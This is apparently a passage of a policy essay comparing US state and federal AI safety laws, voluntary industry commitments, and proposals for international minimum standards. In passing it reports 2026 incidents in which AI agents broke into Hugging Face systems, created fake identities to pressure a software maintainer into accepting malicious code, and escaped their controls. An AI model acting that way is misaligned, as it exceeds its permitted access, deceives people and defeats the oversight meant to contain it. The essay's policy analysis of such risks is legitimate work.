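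Private lawsuits put pressure on companies too. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

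Such a suit could discourage companies from speaking openly about risks, just as fear of liability discourages them from warning each other. California and New York make it harder for large developers to stay silent by requiring them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Both states also prohibit them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's law doesn't let private individuals sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. In a case like Anthropic's or Meta's, the developer and its testing partner could each blame the other for leaving internet access open.

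### Bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill for an AI Safety Board, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Republican Ted Cruz objected, which stopped the bill that day. Because any senator can block such a request, the bill's failure is little evidence of whether a majority would have supported it.

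Bipartisan Senate talks on another bill had also stalled by 29 September. The draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

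In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. A single national law would be simpler for companies than several state laws, but a weak one could remove the duties in California, New York and Illinois and replace them with very little.

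Warner's earlier Secure AI Act falls between Executive Order 14409 and a licensing requirement. As the law firm King & Spalding explains, developers would have to give the government access to covered models, but they wouldn't need its approval to release them or have to fix any problems it found. The NSA director would send them non-binding guidance.

Requiring leading developers to take part in testing would close the biggest gap in the voluntary system, which is that they can refuse. Companies would still decide whether to release their models. That seems a sensible first step while officials are still learning which test results predict real harm.

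### Should the arrangements stay voluntary?

Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that tests are too immature to write into law, and the 2026 incidents support that argument. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. A law requiring every developer to run that test might have caused more break-ins. ChannelWise reports that in UK AISI's July accident, an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

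Tests are still immature, which is a strong reason not to let one score decide whether a company may sell a model, but little reason to let developers hide their results. SB 53 requires large developers to explain what they consider dangerous, how they check for it and what they found, without prescribing a particular test. If their methods are poor, publishing them gives other researchers a chance to improve them.

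Another common argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can revise a pledge much faster than legislators can revise a law. The calculation thresholds in the laws could become outdated, because better training methods let developers build stronger models with fewer calculations. A developer could build a frontier model without exceeding 10^26 calculations, and SB 53 would not cover it.

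Legislators can reduce this problem by letting officials update the details. California's technology department must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. Warner's Secure AI Act would define covered models by what they can do. That definition would stay current longer, but it is harder for a developer to know in advance whether a model has a certain ability than to count the calculations in its training. A law could cover any model that meets either test.

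Voluntary schemes haven't always improved quickly, as the accord's lack of public checks shows. Companies can change a voluntary standard fast when they want to, including by weakening it.

The third argument is that developers and intelligence agencies may share more secrets when neither expects doing so to lead to a fine. Anthropic and the NNSA built their nuclear filter by cooperating, and it is hard to imagine a regulator ordering a company to invent it. Binding rules could also make engineers more careful about what they write down.

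Incident reporting can be both compulsory and confidential. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. An AI law could require a basic incident report while keeping a separate, protected channel for engineers who want to share more.

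Finally, opponents of regulation worry that the United States could lose its lead to China if American companies have to wait for approval and Chinese companies don't. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner answers that the country can have stronger safeguards without losing the race.

Warner is probably right about rules like those in California and New York. Writing a risk summary takes a few people some weeks, and most large developers already produce one. Better protection of model weights would help the United States keep its lead, since stealing a model lets a rival skip years of work. His answer is less convincing for a rule that lets officials delay a release. When rivals are only months behind, a one-month delay gives up much of the lead, so the government would need to show that the longer review finds problems a faster one would miss.

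The arguments for staying voluntary are therefore strongest as arguments against licensing, and none of them justifies letting a developer stay silent after its model has broken into someone else's computers.

### Where the laws fall short

Research exemptions are the most immediate weakness, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's internal model did. California and New York handle this better than the EU in one way, by explicitly requiring large developers to plan for risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its controls. But developers decide what their plans contain, and the laws define incidents narrowly.

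Regulators also have limited means of checking what companies tell them. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but developers don't have to give it models to test. New York's new office, within the Department of Financial Services, will charge developers for its costs. That should help it hire staff, although it will compete for them with companies that can pay far more. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models itself, but it will need technical staff and secure facilities to make much use of that power.

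National and state laws apply only within their jurisdictions. New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A criminal in another country can download an open-weight model whose developer has no business there. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon have capabilities comparable to those of its own agents. Once they do, a duty to report incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic will cover a smaller share of the danger.

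Regulators had done very little enforcement by December 2026. California's law was less than a year old, and New York's and Illinois's had not taken effect. The Commission had sent questions but imposed no penalties. It is therefore too early to compare how well companies obey these laws with how well they keep their pledges. The laws' added effect is also hard to measure, because the largest developers published safety frameworks before California required them.

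Binding rules probably have the least effect on companies that were already careful. They matter more for a developer that would otherwise publish nothing, such as a Seoul signatory that missed the deadline to publish a safety framework. California now requires such a company to publish one if it meets the state's revenue and training thresholds.

### Coordinated minimum standards

Boulanin and colleagues argue that governments should coordinate so that minimum standards apply across the whole AI community. Like the penalty in the two-company game, a minimum standard removes the reward for carelessness, and it leaves each company free to exceed it.

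If only one country adopts the standard, its developers still have to worry about foreign rivals that can skip the tests. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want international coordination as well as national laws. They also want support for smaller companies, which would otherwise find the standard much more expensive to meet than OpenAI or Google would.

Diplomats currently lack an obvious place to negotiate such a standard. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact largely excluded the weaponization of civilian AI, because military uses of AI were outside their scope. The REAIM summits and the talks on autonomous weapons concentrate instead on AI that militaries develop. None of these talks clearly covers a civilian model that helps a criminal attack a power grid.

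Their advice to governments is milder than their diagnosis. They recommend education, independent testing facilities, resources for small companies and sharing evaluation work internationally. All of these would help, but none would force a reluctant developer to meet a minimum standard. The advice may be mild because the EU governments that funded the project had ruled out using it to create new standards or regulation.

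Shared testing is probably the easiest place to start, because countries can pool experts without agreeing on fines. Incident reporting would be a good next step. A cyberattack by an escaped agent may require a report within five days under the EU's code but none in California. California and New York law both let a developer satisfy state reporting rules by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal standard. If governments agreed on what counts as an incident, they could extend the same idea across borders, so that a company would file one report for all participating regulators.
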